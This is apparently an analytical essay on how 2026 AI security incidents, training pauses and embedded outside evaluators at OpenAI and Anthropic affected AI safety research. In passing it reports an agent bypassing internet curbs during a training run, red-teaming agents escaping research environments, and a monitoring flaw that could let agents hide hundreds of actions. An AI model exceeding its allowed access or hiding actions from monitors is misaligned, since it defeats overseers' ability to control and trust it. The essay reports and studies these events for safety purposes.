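OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it halted every run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned RL run.

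The first of these measures did not exempt safety research. A "significant number" of training and evaluation jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's most capable upcoming model, were also waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which implies that some of it had stopped. Scientists under the gain-of-function pause had to apply for an exception and show that their work was urgent, but OpenAI's safety researchers got priority without having to do so. OpenAI did not publish how many safety experiments had stopped or for how long.

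The company continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to gather evidence that its models were aligned before it began the large run. Some safety research went on because the company needed the results to end the pause.

Spending on monitoring rose as well. OpenAI began to require a new monitoring system for all RL training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that the system would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. At that rate, a safety team would be able to run about a sixth fewer of these evaluations unless the company gave it more computing power.

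### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause explicitly included evaluation. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report on the incident of 20 September. OpenAI stopped the training run involved and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

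It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to both evaluation and inference or only to inference. If it applies to both, researchers could still have asked a model questions and studied its answers. Otherwise, even that had to stop. Either way, the quoted passage contains no exception for safety research.

One kind of safety work, red-teaming, expanded anyway because OpenAI had made it a condition for lifting the pause. Red-teamers deliberately try to defeat a system's defences. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them do so. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October.

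OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days. It seems to have counted from the day of the incident but decided on the wider pause later, so evaluation may have stopped for less time. The statement about resuming does not mention evaluation separately, but evaluators have to run a model to test it, so their work presumably restarted when inference did.

A stop of a week or two loses little research time compared with the three years that 11 virus studies lost after 2014. OpenAI could restart quickly because it owned the models, paid for the research and had written the rule itself. It also had strong commercial reasons not to wait. Neither condition would hold under an international halt lasting decades, such as the one MIRI has drafted, so the short interruptions of 2026 are weak evidence of how such a halt would affect alignment research.

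The incident also exposed a problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has proposed requiring one before large training runs, but it already had one in September. That safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although monitoring raised an alert, the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

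Safety cases could still help safety researchers, because a company that needs evidence before a large run has to pay someone to produce it. They could also delay alignment experiments that need large runs. A rule that let small experiments proceed on a simpler safety case would reduce that problem, but the September failure shows why a company might hesitate to relax its checks.

### Access for outside evaluators

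Outside evaluators already had some access before the pauses. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR's access to OpenAI increased during the summer pause. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher examining how OpenAI monitors its agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary and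 not to independently disclose what it removed.

Three researchers from the same two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. Six days was short for the amount of material, and according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. This dependence on agents means a halt to frontier models could slow an investigation even when the investigators have full access to the evidence.

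Other outsiders may have lost access. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that researchers complained that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had withdrawn their limited access. The item gives no number or explanation, so the claim still needs to be confirmed. If the report is right, the companies were giving more access to a few evaluators they had chosen while some other researchers lost theirs.

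### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who can follow a model's development might catch problems that ordinary tests miss. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results reflect how a model behaves in other settings.

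Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. A company's trade secrets can include facts that outsiders need to judge its risks.

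Anthropic had put part of its pledge into practice by 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz collected most of the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | What the evaluator may publish |
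|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and much the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings that Anthropic can't veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
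| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far; METR sets its own priorities within that run | Not stated in the published summary |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
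| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability research on models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Both companies therefore gave outsiders more access after the incidents than before. The Goodfire agreement matters particularly for interpretability because it lets outside specialists study a frontier model while it is being trained, although Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

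OpenAI's terms give the four organisations much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

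OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say over much of the investigation. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that none of them involved checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

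Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. METR is more independent, but an organisation that can only work from inside a laboratory still has to consider whether the laboratory will invite it back.

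### Testers whom nobody invited

In March 2024 more than 100 AI researchers asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney for a legal and technical safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test a product in good faith. Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, which summarises a Washington Post report, explains that testers feared losing their accounts or being sued if they looked for safety problems without permission. The companies wrote their rules to stop misuse, but the rules could also deter people who wanted to report a danger.

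That would be a chilling effect on evaluation, although it came from the companies' terms of use rather than public disapproval of AI. The letter shows that researchers were worried, but not how many had given up a test.

RBC-Ukraine reported that more than 200 researchers signed another letter in 2026 asking for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection of evaluators from company sanctions. The October and November agreements only partly meet these requests, and only for the organisations the companies chose. A graduate student who tests a model without an agreement gains nothing from METR's office at Anthropic. The White House accord that six companies signed in September supports outside assessment but gives no clear instructions for how it should work.

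### Evidence of stigma among AI researchers

The clearest report of fear comes from inside OpenAI. In the autumn the company fired three employees for violating its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside safety organisations.

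If Balesni is right, some employees may be withholding help that evaluators need, including help the company would permit, and that would be a chilling effect on safety work. But he was describing other people's feelings, and he did so after losing his own job. The employees he described also feared their employer, whereas the HIV researchers Joanna Kempner interviewed feared politicians and activists who despised their subject. A stigma on superintelligence would resemble the HIV researchers' situation more than the employees'.

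Some researchers have also left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats from AI, which CNBC mentions as background to Amodei's call for slower development. People who leave because they think the work is dangerous are acting on their own judgement, though disapproval from friends or colleagues could make leaving easier. CNBC does not say whether these researchers worked on safety or what they did next, so their departures could have reduced safety research, moved it elsewhere or had no effect on it.

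Outside evaluators seem to have gained standing. CNBC described their field as a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry and said companies were now asking it to come to the rescue. The incidents made people distrust the AI laboratories, which responded by seeking out safety researchers. In 2014, by contrast, the laboratory accidents brought virologists more suspicion and less funding.

This new prominence could also expose evaluators to disapproval. Reuters reported that AI companies were presenting outside evaluation as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. People who want superintelligence prohibited could reasonably see these evaluators as helping the companies continue. Some commenters on Geoffrey Miller's 2023 essay already saw safety researchers that way. However, the reports on the 2026 agreements do not describe anyone shunning METR or Apollo for working with the companies.

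None of these accounts measures stigma. They contain no survey of AI researchers about work they have avoided, no count of people who refused jobs or collaborations with frontier laboratories, and no case of a university or funder withdrawing from safety research because of the controversy. The incidents are also very recent. Kempner surveyed researchers two to three years after Congress attacked their grants. A student who decided against working on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 might not appear in any figures for years.

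If people were avoiding the laboratories, an early sign could be a fall in applications to the laboratories' safety teams relative to applications to safety groups that do not work with the laboratories. Researchers would need figures for both from before July 2026. They would also have to separate the effect of public disapproval from that of the firings at OpenAI, which gave safety researchers another reason to stay away.
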